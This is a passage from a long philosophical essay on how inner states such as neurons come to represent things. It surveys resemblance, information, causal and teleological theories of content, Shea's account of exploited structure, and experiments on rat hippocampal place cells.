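Restricting the relation to firing rates still doesn't connect the neurons to these particular towns. Suppose a family has four children aged 2, 3, 5 and 9. The gaps between their ages, like the distances between neighbouring towns, are in the ratio 1:2:4, so the neurons match the children exactly as well as they match the towns.

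### Correspondence runs both ways

If the four neurons are isomorphic to the four towns, then the towns are isomorphic to the neurons, but nobody thinks that a town represents a neuron. Nelson Goodman made this objection to the theory that pictures represent things by resembling them. A sitter resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, but few things represent themselves.

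Homomorphisms don't escape this, even though they can be one-way. If two neurons both map to town B, no function can reverse the mapping to lead from the towns back to the neurons. But the direction of a mapping doesn't show which side represents the other. When a road map shows a whole town as a single dot, the many-to-one mapping runs from the houses to the map, yet the map represents the houses.

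Statistical correlation is symmetric too. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ equals that between $Y$ and $X$, so an eagle carries as much information about the call as the call does about the eagle. Dependence has a direction, since the mercury depends on the weather and not the other way round. But in reply to philosophers who explain reference by causes alone, Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves point out that causal relations are everywhere and that not every effect represents its cause.

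### Ruling out the trivial cases

One remedy is to admit only natural relations, such as distance, loudness or firing rate, which rules out $V$ and the property of belonging to a vegetarian. But a match between natural relations can still go unused. Shea notes that eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards than snakes. Suppose that vervets' eagle call were also shriller than their leopard call, and their leopard call shriller than their snake call. The order of the calls by shrillness would then match the order of the predators by height, and both relations are natural. But the match would make no difference to vervets, because they respond to each call without comparing it with the others.

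A stricter remedy is to require that the relation among the units affect later processing. Shea says that processing in a rat's hippocampus is sensitive to which neurons fire together but not to the colour of their cell bodies or their position in the layer. It can be hard to tell which relations have effects. Neurons in the primary visual cortex are arranged like the patches of retina they respond to, which looks very much like a map, but neuroscientists debate whether this arrangement affects later processing.

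Even a relation that has effects may match something irrelevant. If shriller calls startled vervets more, differences in shrillness would affect their behavior, but the match with height would still be a coincidence. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) therefore requires that the isomorphism itself be used. For Shea, this means that processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the units, and that the relation among the things must matter to the system's tasks.

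Requiring that the units be used seems the most promising of these, because it also helps with the other difficulties. If the four neurons guide someone's driving, that is a reason to match them with the towns rather than the children. Use also gives the correspondence a direction, since the driver uses the neurons to get around the towns and not the reverse.

Burge still wouldn't call every such state a representation. The eye's first registration of the image on the retina covaries with the pattern of light, causally depends on it, has the function of doing so, and matches its spatial layout. Later stages of vision use it. Burge classes it only as information registration, which he also attributes to bacteria that respond to light. In his view, a representation must have conditions under which it would be accurate, and vision scientists don't attribute such conditions to the registration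 of the retinal image. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Burge in support of their account, but by Burge's standard a state could meet their description without representing anything.

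## Can correlation settle what an inner unit represents?

Four neurons can match the spacing of four towns and the ages of four children equally well, so something besides structure has to connect them with the towns. That connection may be whatever causes the neurons to fire. If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in causal theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who raised problems of this kind for theories based on resemblance.

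According to the simplest causal theory, an inner unit represents dogs if dogs make it fire. But a fox in poor light might make it fire too, and so might a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" A causal theory has to explain why the unit represents dogs rather than these other causes.

### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske built his theory from the mathematics of communication, which measures how much information a channel carries on average. He wanted to know what one particular signal carries about one particular thing. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines this with conditional probability. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

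$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this certain and it wasn't certain before.

Dretske insists on a probability of 1 because a lower threshold has odd results. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a fruit is ripe (0.91) and the information that it is a plum (0.91) but not that it is a ripe plum, because the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Information would also be lost in transmission. In a chain of ten messages, each making the one before it 0.91 probable, the last could leave the original fact less than 40 per cent probable, although every link met the threshold. And someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that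 it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it a mistake to require a probability of 1. Hardly any real signal seems able to meet that requirement, since gauges break. Dretske replies that we always calculate such probabilities against a background that we treat as fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. We ignore the possibility that the spring in the gauge has turned to putty, just as we ignore the air in a refrigerator when we call it empty.

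The probability must also reflect a real dependence, so a thermometer in one flat carries no information about the temperature of the flat next door, even if both happen to be at 22°C.

On this definition, information cannot be false. If a signal carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, then there is petrol in the tank. Beliefs can be false, so a belief's content can't simply be the information it carries.

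### Dogs, and foxes at dusk

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem. Suppose that a woman meets 200 dogs, 100 foxes at dusk and 700 other animals, and that a group of neurons in her brain fires for 190 of the dogs, 60 of the foxes and nothing else. "Dog or fox at dusk" fits these figures better than "dog" does, even though the natural description is that the neurons represent dogs and that she mistook 60 foxes for dogs.

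| Proposed content | Probability that it applies, given a firing | Firings where it doesn't apply | Animals it applies to that caused no firing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 76% | 60 | 10 | 0.45 bits |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 100% | 0 | 50 | 0.62 bits |

By Dretske's definition, a firing carries the information that a dog or a fox at dusk is present, but not that a dog is present. The neurons miss more animals if they mean "dog or fox at dusk" than if they mean "dog", but there are fewer mismatches in total (50 against 70), and neurons that stay silent don't misrepresent anything. If the neurons mean "dog or fox at dusk", all 250 firings were correct and she never made a mistake. Anything else that set them off could be added to the disjunction in the same way, so she could never make a mistake.

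Looking for the best overall fit instead of certainty doesn't help much. If only 10 per cent of the dusk foxes had set off the neurons, "dog" would have 20 mismatches and the disjunction 100, so the ten fox-caused firings would count as errors. But those ten foxes may well have had something in common, such as facing away from her, and "dog, or fox at dusk seen from behind" would then fit better than "dog". It would also be strange if mistaking a fox for a dog stopped being a mistake once she did it often enough.

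Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, from 1999, allows only natural kinds as contents, which excludes "dog or fox at dusk". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members cause it most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of the thinker's actual encounters with them. Dogs set off the neurons in 95 per cent of encounters and foxes in no more than 60, so the neurons mean "dog". But if the woman has met one coyote in her life and took it for a dog, the figure for coyotes is 100 per cent. Taken strictly, the theory then implies that her neurons have meant "coyote" ever since. Even where the theory gives the right answer, it depends heavily on the restriction to natural kinds, which doesn't come from the statistics.

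### What learning adds

Dretske's own solution starts with maps, where a patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place. It means this even if the map-maker was mistaken and there is none, because the function of blue ink on maps is to carry that information. Dretske thinks neurons acquire functions through learning, without anyone assigning them. A child who sees enough birds and non-birds, with corrections, develops an inner structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an airplane later triggers this structure and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief.

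All water contains oxygen, so one might ask why a child taught to recognise water hasn't learned to recognise oxygen. Dretske answers that we can test the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen. The child won't call them water, which shows that the properties carrying the information about oxygen didn't cause the child's responses in training.

Fodor objected that training a pupil to recognise dogs doesn't settle whether the pupil has learned to recognise only dogs. Suppose the pupil takes a fox for a dog after training ends. The fox would have had the same effect during training, so the pupil may have learned to recognise dogs-or-foxes all along. Appealing to what the teacher meant to teach would explain the content of the pupil's thoughts by the content of the teacher's, but the theory was supposed to explain how anyone's thoughts get their content. Fodor also doubted that there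 is any principled point at which learning ends and mistakes begin.

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske put more weight on what a state does. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates the theory with a rat in a box where pressing a bar delivers food only when a light is on. At first, the rat's inner state for the light has no connection with bar-pressing. Training makes the state a cause of bar-pressing because it indicates the light, and this gives it the function of indicating the light. The state is then a representation, and since it helps to control behaviour, Dretske counts it as a belief or something close to one.

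Stich asks why the function of the rat's state is to indicate the light. In his version of the box, closing one switch both turns on the light and connects the bar to the food dispenser, so the state also indicates that the switch is closed and that pressing the bar will produce food. Surely the training worked because of the food. Stich admits that he has no idea how to choose among these contents.

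He also finds that indication itself can be indeterminate. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and viceroys look like monarchs. Suppose a region has no viceroys at one end and plenty at the other. A bird's inner state indicates monarchs at the first end and monarchs-or-viceroys at the second. Viceroys gradually become more common in between, so there is no principled place to draw a line. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, Dretske's theory doesn't determine whether it has made a mistake.

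### Why the dog and not the light?

When the woman sees a dog, light from the dog forms a pattern on each retina, which sets off further activity that ends in the firing. Each of these steps correlates with the firing, and the later ones usually correlate with it better than the dog does. A dog behind a hedge produces no dog-like pattern on the retina and no firing, while a fox at dusk may produce both. A theory that assigns content by the strongest correlation will therefore tend to pick the retinal pattern, and explaining why the content is the dog instead is known as the distance problem. Stampe's suggestion that only causes operating in normal conditions count might exclude foxes at dusk, but it doesn't exclude the retinal pattern, because dogs cause the firing through that pattern even in good light.

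Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-poor water, they misrepresented where it was. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they indicated it correctly, even though the bacteria died.

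He replied that only creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing have determinate contents. Someone who can learn to recognise dogs by their bark, their smell or a rattling lead has no fixed list of sensory patterns that her state could stand for instead of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that this seems to rule out misrepresentation in innate perceptual systems, and philosophers still dispute whether the reply works for learned ones.

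### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor thought that the theory should look at how causal laws depend on one another, not at how strong the correlations are. Foxes set off the woman's neurons only because dogs do and foxes can look like dogs. If dogs stopped having this effect, so would foxes. But if she learned to spot a fox's tail and foxes stopped having the effect, dogs would still have it. In outline, an inner symbol means *dog* if:

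- it is a law that dogs cause the symbol;
- anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at the present time and isn't just a matter of history.

The last condition deals with Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the sound of a bell only because food had made them salivate first. Without that condition, the dogs' salivation might count as meaning "food".

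This theory improves on counting mismatches because the percentages don't matter. Foxes could set off the neurons 99 per cent of the time, and those firings would still be mistakes as long as the fox law depended on the dog law.

However, the theory has trouble with causes that bypass perception. A well-placed electrode could make the neurons fire even if dogs couldn't, so the law linking electrodes to the firing doesn't depend on the law linking dogs to it. The neurons therefore fail the second condition, as probably every group of neurons does.

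The distance problem also returns. Suppose dogs always affected the neurons through a single pattern on the retina. If the pattern stopped activating the neurons, dogs would stop activating them too, but if dogs changed their appearance, the pattern would still activate them. The law connecting dogs to the neurons then depends on the law connecting the pattern to them, and not the reverse, so the theory implies that the neurons mean the pattern. In reality, dogs affect the neurons through many patterns, as well as through barks and smells, and no single one is essential. But each could still activate the neurons if dogs came to look and sound different, so none depends on dogs. There is then no single law on which all the others depend, and the theory assigns the neurons no content.

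If the aim is to explain content without presupposing it, the most serious objection concerns where the dependence comes from. A firing is a chemical event, and many things might cause it independently. If foxes cause it only because dogs do, the obvious explanation is that the woman mistakes foxes for dogs, but this assumes that the firing already means "dog". *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that Fodor's defenders have to show that the laws governing actual thinkers depend on one another in the right way, not just describe hypothetical thinkers who meet his conditions.

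### Functions that a state can fail to perform

Teleosemantic theories develop Dretske's idea that a representation has a function. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever its predecessors did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but selection favoured them for the pumping. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can no longer pump. Similarly, a state could have the function of occurring when dogs are present and yet occur when there is only a fox. Most teleosemanticists think learning can create functions too, so natural selection needn't shape each state directly.

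Ruth Millikan focuses on the system that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. For her, a representation's content is the condition it had to match on the past occasions when responding to it had the benefits that kept such consumers in existence. *Teleosemantics* applies her analysis to vervet alarm calls, whose consumers are the monkeys that hear them. Vervets run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call, and each call is true in the circumstances where the response helps the listener survive.

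This means that a signal's content doesn't depend on its reliability. Suppose that nine in ten leopard calls are false alarms, so that a call makes a leopard only 10 per cent probable, far below Dretske's standard. Running up a tree has still helped vervets only when there was a leopard, so the call means "leopard" and the false alarms are mistakes. The distance problem also seems to disappear, because leopards, not the light reflected from them, killed vervets.

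The same correlation can also support different contents in different users. Suppose a rabbit has neurons with the same figures as the woman's, 95 per cent for dogs and 60 per cent for foxes at dusk, and it freezes when they fire. Freezing protects rabbits from foxes as well as dogs, so the rabbit's neurons plausibly mean something like "predator", and they are correct when they fire at a fox. If the woman uses her neurons to decide which animals to call over and pat, they are in error when they fire at a fox.

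### The frog

A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, which is usually an insect. Fodor argued that if flies and small dark moving things always coincided in the frog's surroundings, snapping at either would be equally adaptive, so there would be no fact about which of them the frog's detector had the function of detecting. Millikan and Karen Neander both think there is a fact, but they disagree about what it is.

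For Millikan, the consumer of the frog's visual state is the mechanism that catches prey. This mechanism has kept frogs alive by feeding them, which it could do only when the state coincided with food. The state therefore means "frog food here now".

Neander starts from the system that produces the state. In her view, a perceptual state represents whatever natural selection favoured the system for responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion. It has never responded to nutritional value as such, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. So the state represents something small, dark and moving. To handle the distance problem, Neander adds that the visual system responds to light on the retina as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse, so the state represents the object rather than the light.

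| What sets off the frog's visual state | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A black pellet that someone flicks past | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, if the frog has brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. A mutation gives some kimu a pleasant inner state caused by red things, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, "red". Millikan accepts the consequence and argues that what a state represents needn't be what causes it.

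Diseased flies raise a similar worry for her theory. They don't benefit a frog, so the theory might seem to imply that the frog represents food free of infection. She replies that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific state only if it were sensitive to signs of infection, and it isn't. This seems right, but it relies on what the producer can detect, which brings her closer to Neander's view.

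The contents Neander assigns suit the science of vision, which explains how an eye and brain pick out small moving things. Millikan's suit an explanation of why snapping at those things benefits the frog. However, Neander's theory covers only perceptual states, and it would be hard to extend to all concepts, since tomorrow cannot cause anyone's thoughts about it. The idea of function alone does not decide between the two theories, because both appeal to the same evolutionary history.

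### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined an accidental collision of particles that produces a perfect physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, would walk home and talk to Davidson's friends, who would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, his inner states have no functions, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that he has no beliefs, which many people find incredible.

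Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide. The idea that something could be water without being H₂O was natural in 1700, but false. Likewise, if content depends by nature on history, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible, even if he is easy to imagine. David Papineau argues instead that Swampman might well have beliefs, but that teleosemantics describes what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't reduce content to function while granting that content could exist without function.

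Other philosophers define functions without appeal to history. For Bence Nanay, roughly, a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a compromise from Shea, in which Swampman begins without settled contents but acquires them as he learns from feedback. Artificial systems might also acquire contents this way, through training.

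A swamp copy of a touch typist, a physical duplicate formed by chance, would type perfectly from her first minute, and we could explain her finger movements without mentioning any past. But if she typed "qnd" for "and" on a French keyboard, we would need a reason to say that her inner layout is for English keyboards before we could call this a mistake. She lacks the history that gives us this reason in the original typist's case, which is practice on an English keyboard.

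### Correlation and implicit belief

The ordinary typist practised on an English keyboard. Her inner unit for the letter A correlates with a place on that keyboard, with a movement of her left little finger and with an "a" appearing on the screen. On a French keyboard, the same movement to the same place doesn't produce an "a". Years of practice recruited the unit to get her finger to the A key, so on the French keyboard it misrepresents where that key is, rather than correctly representing something else. If she stays in Paris, she will relearn the layout, and no theory discussed here determines the day on which her unit stops being wrong. That seems tolerable, since it is probably vague when anyone has learned anything.

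Sita may hear the word "bat" many times for every bat she sees, so her concept of the animal may correlate more strongly with the word than with bats. If the strongest correlation fixed content, that concept would probably be a concept of the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's phrase "systematically correlate" doesn't rule this out, so their account needs some further reason to say that the concept is about bats.

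Some implicit beliefs may not correlate with what they represent. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that if there are no colours in the world, our colour experiences are wrong in the same way every time, and that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this. She also discusses a representation of things as intrinsically heavy. Someone who represents things this way would expect a dumbbell to be as hard to lift on the Moon as on Earth, without ever having put this into words. Nothing is intrinsically heavy, so the person's inner state can't correlate with intrinsic heaviness.

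A strong correlation between a unit and dogs is good evidence that the unit represents them, because a state that came to track dogs through learning or evolution will usually occur when they are around. But correlation alone can't make the unit represent dogs, since the unit will also correlate with foxes and retinal patterns. The unit's function, or how the rest of the system uses it, must determine which correlation counts. Even that may not be enough for belief. In a remark quoted at the front of Shea's book, Martin Davies suggests that "huffing and puffing with correlation and function" might explain the content of subdoxastic states, which feed into beliefs but are cut off from most reasoning, but is unlikely to work for beliefs themselves.

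## Can shared structure settle what inner units represent?

Suppose a group of neurons has the function of firing in response to dogs, so that firing in response to a fox is a mistake. We can still ask why the neurons count as representing dogs, and not just as a link in a causal chain from dogs to behaviour. A doorbell's wiring has the function of carrying a current when someone presses the button, but few people would say that it represents visitors. Many philosophers have therefore turned from the responses of single units to structures of many units, which a system might use as a traveller uses a map.

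### What a representation has to do

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, argues that anyone who posits inner representations must say what these states do as representations. He calls this the job description challenge and illustrates it with a biologist who calls an organ a pump but explains that it works by absorbing a chemical, as a sponge does. Her explanation doesn't show why the organ counts as a pump. Similarly, a theorist who calls a brain state a representation but describes it only as passing on a signal, as a relay does, hasn't shown why it counts as a representation.

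A theory of content doesn't meet this challenge by itself. The position of a compass needle depends on magnetic north, which may explain why it means what it does. But someone could understand this without knowing that a compass works as a representation because walkers use it to find out which way they are facing. A brain has no such user inside it, and if it had one, we would have to explain that user's understanding in turn. So Ramsey wants a job that a mere mechanism can do but that is still recognisably the job of a representation.

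In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a later chapter of the same book, Ramsey argues that detectors have no such job. Sprevak's *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (2011) illustrates the argument with a gun's firing pin. The pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and gunsmiths install it for that reason, so it roughly meets Dretske's conditions for representing the trigger. But it only transmits a force. Ramsey thinks the same of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Once we know what makes such a neuron fire and what its firing causes, saying that it represents an edge adds nothing.

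*Representation Re-construed* defends counting detectors as representations by arguing that scientists ascribe such representations only to systems they regard as organisms, which excludes a gun and its firing pin. This may well describe how scientists talk, but it doesn't explain what an organism's detectors do that a firing pin doesn't.

A mountaineer can plan a descent on a map because distances and directions on it correspond to those on the mountain, and we can hardly explain why the plan works without saying what the marks stand for. Ramsey holds that some inner structures play the same role, because a system can work something out on an inner model and act on the result. Sprevak points out that the model's content might still come from something other than its structure, such as its causal history. The structure could then explain why the model is useful without explaining what it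 represents.

### Cummins on contents and targets

In his 1996 book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Robert Cummins argued that an inner structure represents whatever has the same structure. He distinguished what a structure represents from its target, which is whatever the system applies it to on a given occasion. The system is in error when it applies a structure to a target that doesn't match.

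Shea describes a driverless car, invented by Cummins, that carries a long card with a winding slot. As the car moves, cogs on its rear axle pull the card past a pin, which sits in the slot and steers the wheels. Where the slot bends right, the car turns right. In a maze whose turns match the slot's, the car reaches the end without touching the walls, although it has no sensors to detect them.

Suppose that the slot bends to the right after two metres but the maze turns left, so the car hits the wall. If the card could represent only a maze that it matched and was in, it would represent nothing here, and there would be no mistake to explain. Cummins can explain the mistake by saying that the card represents a path that turns right, while its target, this maze, turns left.

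Likewise, the typist's inner layout has the structure of an English keyboard, but its target is the French keyboard she is using. The distinction also covers maps that match no real place. A map of Leeds that omits a street has exactly the structure of a possible town without that street. On Cummins's view, the map represents such a town correctly, and the error lies in applying it to Leeds.

This solves the problem of error, but it also means that the card represents anything else with the same shape as its slot, which may include several rivers and mountain roads. The target narrows down the candidates, but nothing about the card determines the target, which depends on where someone has put the car or, in an animal, on the function of the mechanism that uses the structure. Cummins therefore needs functions as much as teleosemanticists do, though to fix targets rather than contents.

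### O'Brien and Opie on resemblance

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) defined the relevant kind of resemblance more carefully, and Lee and Calder (2023) adopt their definition in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*. Roughly, one system structurally resembles another when physical relations among its parts preserve some of the relations among the other's parts.

The word "physical" excludes relations that a theorist makes up by listing pairs, as well as some that psychologists have accepted. Randy Gallistel, whose work on animal learning influenced Shea, allowed that written numerals could be isomorphic to masses through a code, although no physical relation orders the marks "7" and "8". Shea objects that a look-up table with a separate response for each symbol would then qualify, even though it makes no use of the relations among its symbols.

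Few representations match their objects exactly. Sprevak complains that isomorphism is too strict a requirement, since a crude map of the United Kingdom can represent the country without being isomorphic to it. O'Brien and Opie's definition requires the map to preserve only some relations, such as Wales being west of England.

A brain physically resembles far more things than it represents. Even if only physical properties such as firing rates count, the same four neurons can resemble both four towns and four children. Resemblance limits what a structure could represent, but something else must determine which of those things it does represent.

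### Four conditions on use

Paweł Gładziejewski proposed in 2015 that the answer lies partly in how a system uses the structure. Lee and Calder defend his four conditions:

- **Structural correspondence.** Relations within the structure match relations among things that matter to the system's task.
- **Guidance of action.** The system exploits this match in acting.
- **Use in the target's absence.** The system can use the structure when it is not in contact with the things in question.
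- **Detectable error.** The system can register a mismatch between the structure and its target, and adjust the structure.

The match only has to be as close as the task demands. Lee and Calder note that a system could detect an error without correcting it, but they treat the two abilities together because it is hard to observe detection without correction. They claim that anything that meets the four conditions is a representation, not that every representation meets them.

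The typist seems to qualify. The directions and distances of her stored finger movements match the arrangement of the keys, and these stored movements guide her typing. When she wiggles her fingers in the air to find the letter to the left of J, she uses the stored layout without a keyboard. She can tell she has made an error when she sees a wrong letter on the screen, and if she stays in Paris she will revise the stored layout.

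But she may just have 26 separate habits, one for each letter. Her finger movements would still form a pattern that matches the keyboard, but nothing in her brain would use the relation between H and J. When she wiggles her fingers, she might only be setting off the habits one at a time and noticing where her fingers go. To settle this, we need an account of what it is for a system to use a relation among its units, and Shea's is the most detailed.

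### Tasks and their history

Shea explains content by the tasks a system performs and the relations between its inner states and the world that help it perform them. He limits the theory to processes within a mind, such as those that control reaching, and expects beliefs and conscious states to need a different theory.

A task function, in his terminology, is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has a suitable history. For example, a mountain chickadee can return to food it has hidden from many starting points and under varied conditions, which makes this outcome robust. Three kinds of history can stabilise an outcome, meaning that its past effects help to explain why the system still produces it:

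- **Natural selection.** Chickadees that found their hidden food had more offspring.
- **Learning from feedback.** Finding food has rewarded this bird, so it repeats what worked.
- **Survival.** The food has kept this bird alive, and its ability to find food has survived with it.

All three apply to the chickadee, but any one is enough. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its own brain's reward centres acquires a task function through learning, even though this does nothing for its survival or its offspring. Deliberate design can also provide task functions in place of such a history. But a designed system gets its tasks from the designer's thoughts, so it can't show where content originally comes from.

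In this list, Shea counts survival only for organisms, to exclude cases like a leaking gas hose. The hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to fix it. The leak then persists because of its effects, but it would be odd to say that leaking is the hose's task.

The required history can be short, so on Shea's account Swampman can acquire contents as he learns. Shea imagines two monkeys with the same origin, one that reaches accurately for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees too far to the right. At first, neither succeeds or fails at anything. Once the accurate monkey has fed itself for a while, getting grapes becomes one of its task functions, and a later miss is a failure.

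### Exploited correlation

Shea illustrates how tasks turn correlations into contents with a simple machine that moves along a line. The machine has an inner state $r$ that varies with its position and another, $t$, that sets where it stops. It computes

$$\delta = t - r$$

and drives until $\delta$ is zero. At first $t$ changes at random, but when the machine happens to stop at a charger, the charge fixes $t$ at its current value. From then on, the machine returns to the charger from anywhere on the line. If the charger is 70 centimetres from the left end, it might behave as follows.

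| Situation | $r$ | $t$ | $\delta$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 cm | 20 | 70 | 50 | Drives right |
| At 90 cm | 90 | 70 | −20 | Drives left |
| At 55 cm, with a fault that adds 15 to $r$ | 70 | 70 | 0 | Stops 15 cm short of the charger |

Reaching the charger is now a task function. The correlation between $r$ and the machine's position helps explain how it reaches the charger, so $r$ represents position. With the fault, $r$ misrepresents the position by 15 centimetres, which explains the failure.

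A correlation can help explain the machine's success without determining what $r$ represents. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, $r$ also correlates with brightness. But brightness matters to the machine's success only because it varies with position, so an explanation in terms of brightness has to include this extra fact. Shea holds that a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains the system's performance without needing such an extra fact.

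On this view, the frog's visual state is about food, as Millikan holds, because its correlation with small dark moving things has helped frogs only when those things were food.

Shea also offers a practical test. If researchers could strengthen each of a state's correlations in turn, the best candidate for its content would be the correlation whose strengthening most improved the system's performance. Still, the correlation between $t$ and the location of a charger explains the machine's behaviour no better than the correlation between $t$ and the location of something worth reaching. Shea doesn't think anything decides between these contents in so simple a machine.

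### Exploited structural correspondence

Shea treats structures in a parallel way, developing the proposal of *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*. He requires that later processing be sensitive to the relation among the units, and that the relation among the things matter to the system's tasks. He also requires that the correspondence directly explain how the system performs those tasks. A correspondence that meets all these requirements fixes content, so that when two units stand in the relevant relation, they represent that the two corresponding things stand in the matching relation.

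A hypothetical case shows why the requirement of sensitivity matters. The neurons a rat uses to navigate could, by chance, be darker the further east their corresponding places lie. The order of shades would then match the order of places perfectly, and both relations are natural ones. But the rat's brain isn't sensitive to the colours of its neurons. If the colours changed, the rat would find its food as easily as before, so the correspondence explains none of its behaviour.

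An animal may also fail to exploit a correspondence that looks useful. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of its dance from the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. Two dances that differ by 30 degrees indicate directions that differ by 30 degrees. But on the standard description of their behaviour, bees respond to each dance alone, as vervets do to each alarm call, so they exploit only the correlation between dances and directions.

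The systematic relation between dances and directions is still useful, because it lets bees respond correctly to an angle that no bee has danced before, and a slightly wrong dance sends them in roughly the right direction. Shea calls such signs organised. He distinguishes this from structural representation, in which an animal uses several parts of a structure together to make a single decision.

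Cummins's car exploits the card's structure. The car can't sense where it is, so it uses the distance it has travelled to move the pin to the right part of the card. But suppose a sensor constantly tracked the car's location and moved the pin to the matching point. Each point would then trigger its own response, as each of the typist's habits might, and the spatial relations between points would no longer matter.

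### Place cells

The best-known candidate for an exploited structure in a brain is in the rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. It contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. Shea reproduces recordings of 32 place cells, made in a square arena. One cell fires only when the rat is in the top-right corner, and another when it is about halfway down the left side.

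Individually, place cells are detectors and don't amount to a map. The relation that matters is co-activation, since cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The cells' positions in the hippocampus don't match the positions of the places. When a rat is resting or about to move, its place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes it isn't travelling.

Shea supposes that rats use these sequences to choose short routes. One route to food might pass through two intermediate places and another through four. If each step from cell to cell takes equally long, the shorter route's three-step sequence finishes before the other's five-step sequence. The rat could therefore choose the shorter route without trying either. In most detailed models, activity spreads from the goal across many connected cells at once, but these models use the same links.

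If something like this is right, the two claims in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account are both true of the place cells, for different reasons. Correlation explains which place each cell stands for, because the cell fires when the rat is there. The exploited correspondence explains why a link between two cells represents that their places are close together. The same network of links might also match the friendships in some school, but that match would not explain how the rat finds food.

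Shea argues that correlation alone does not explain content, because structure can give a unit content even if the unit has no correlation of its own. He accepts that rats form the links between cells by exploring, and that a link therefore makes it more probable that two places are close. But suppose a new cell joined the network and responded to no place when the rat was there. It could still stand for a place because of its links to other cells, much as an unlabelled dot on a map picks out a location by its position among the labelled ones.

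### What the experiments support

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 neurons at once from rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. They tested four rats. Each day, one well served as home, and a rat alternated between looking for liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning to the home well for more. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a brief sequence that traced a path from its current position towards the home well. These sequences predicted the route the rat then took, even when it had not made that trip before.

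This result supports structural correspondence, because the order of firing matched the order of places along a path. It also supports use in the target's absence, because the cells fired for places where the rat wasn't. It is weaker evidence for guidance of action, since the sequences might merely accompany a plan the rat makes elsewhere in its brain.

Gillespie and colleagues (2021) give a reason to take that possibility seriously in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*. They recorded sequences in rats about to make a choice from memory in a maze. The sequences did not predict the choice, and more often traced routes to places where the rats had found rewards earlier or hadn't been recently, which suggests that the sequences help store memories. Perhaps rats use them for planning in some tasks but not others.

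Showing that place cells guide action requires changing their activity. Robinson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Targeted activation of hippocampal place cells drives memory-guided spatial behavior*, using mice that had learned to lick for a reward at one spot on a virtual-reality track. The experimenters identified where cells fired, then used light to activate a few chosen cells while a mouse was somewhere else on the track. Activating cells for the reward spot made the mice more likely to lick, as if they had arrived, while activating cells for the start of the track tended to make them run past the reward.

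That is strong evidence that the cells guide action, but it mainly bears on their role as detectors. A mouse that licks when its reward cells fire is relying on the correlation between those cells and a place. A direct test of whether the animal uses the structure would change the links between cells instead. Experimenters could make the cells for two distant places activate each other, then see whether the animal starts to treat those places as close.

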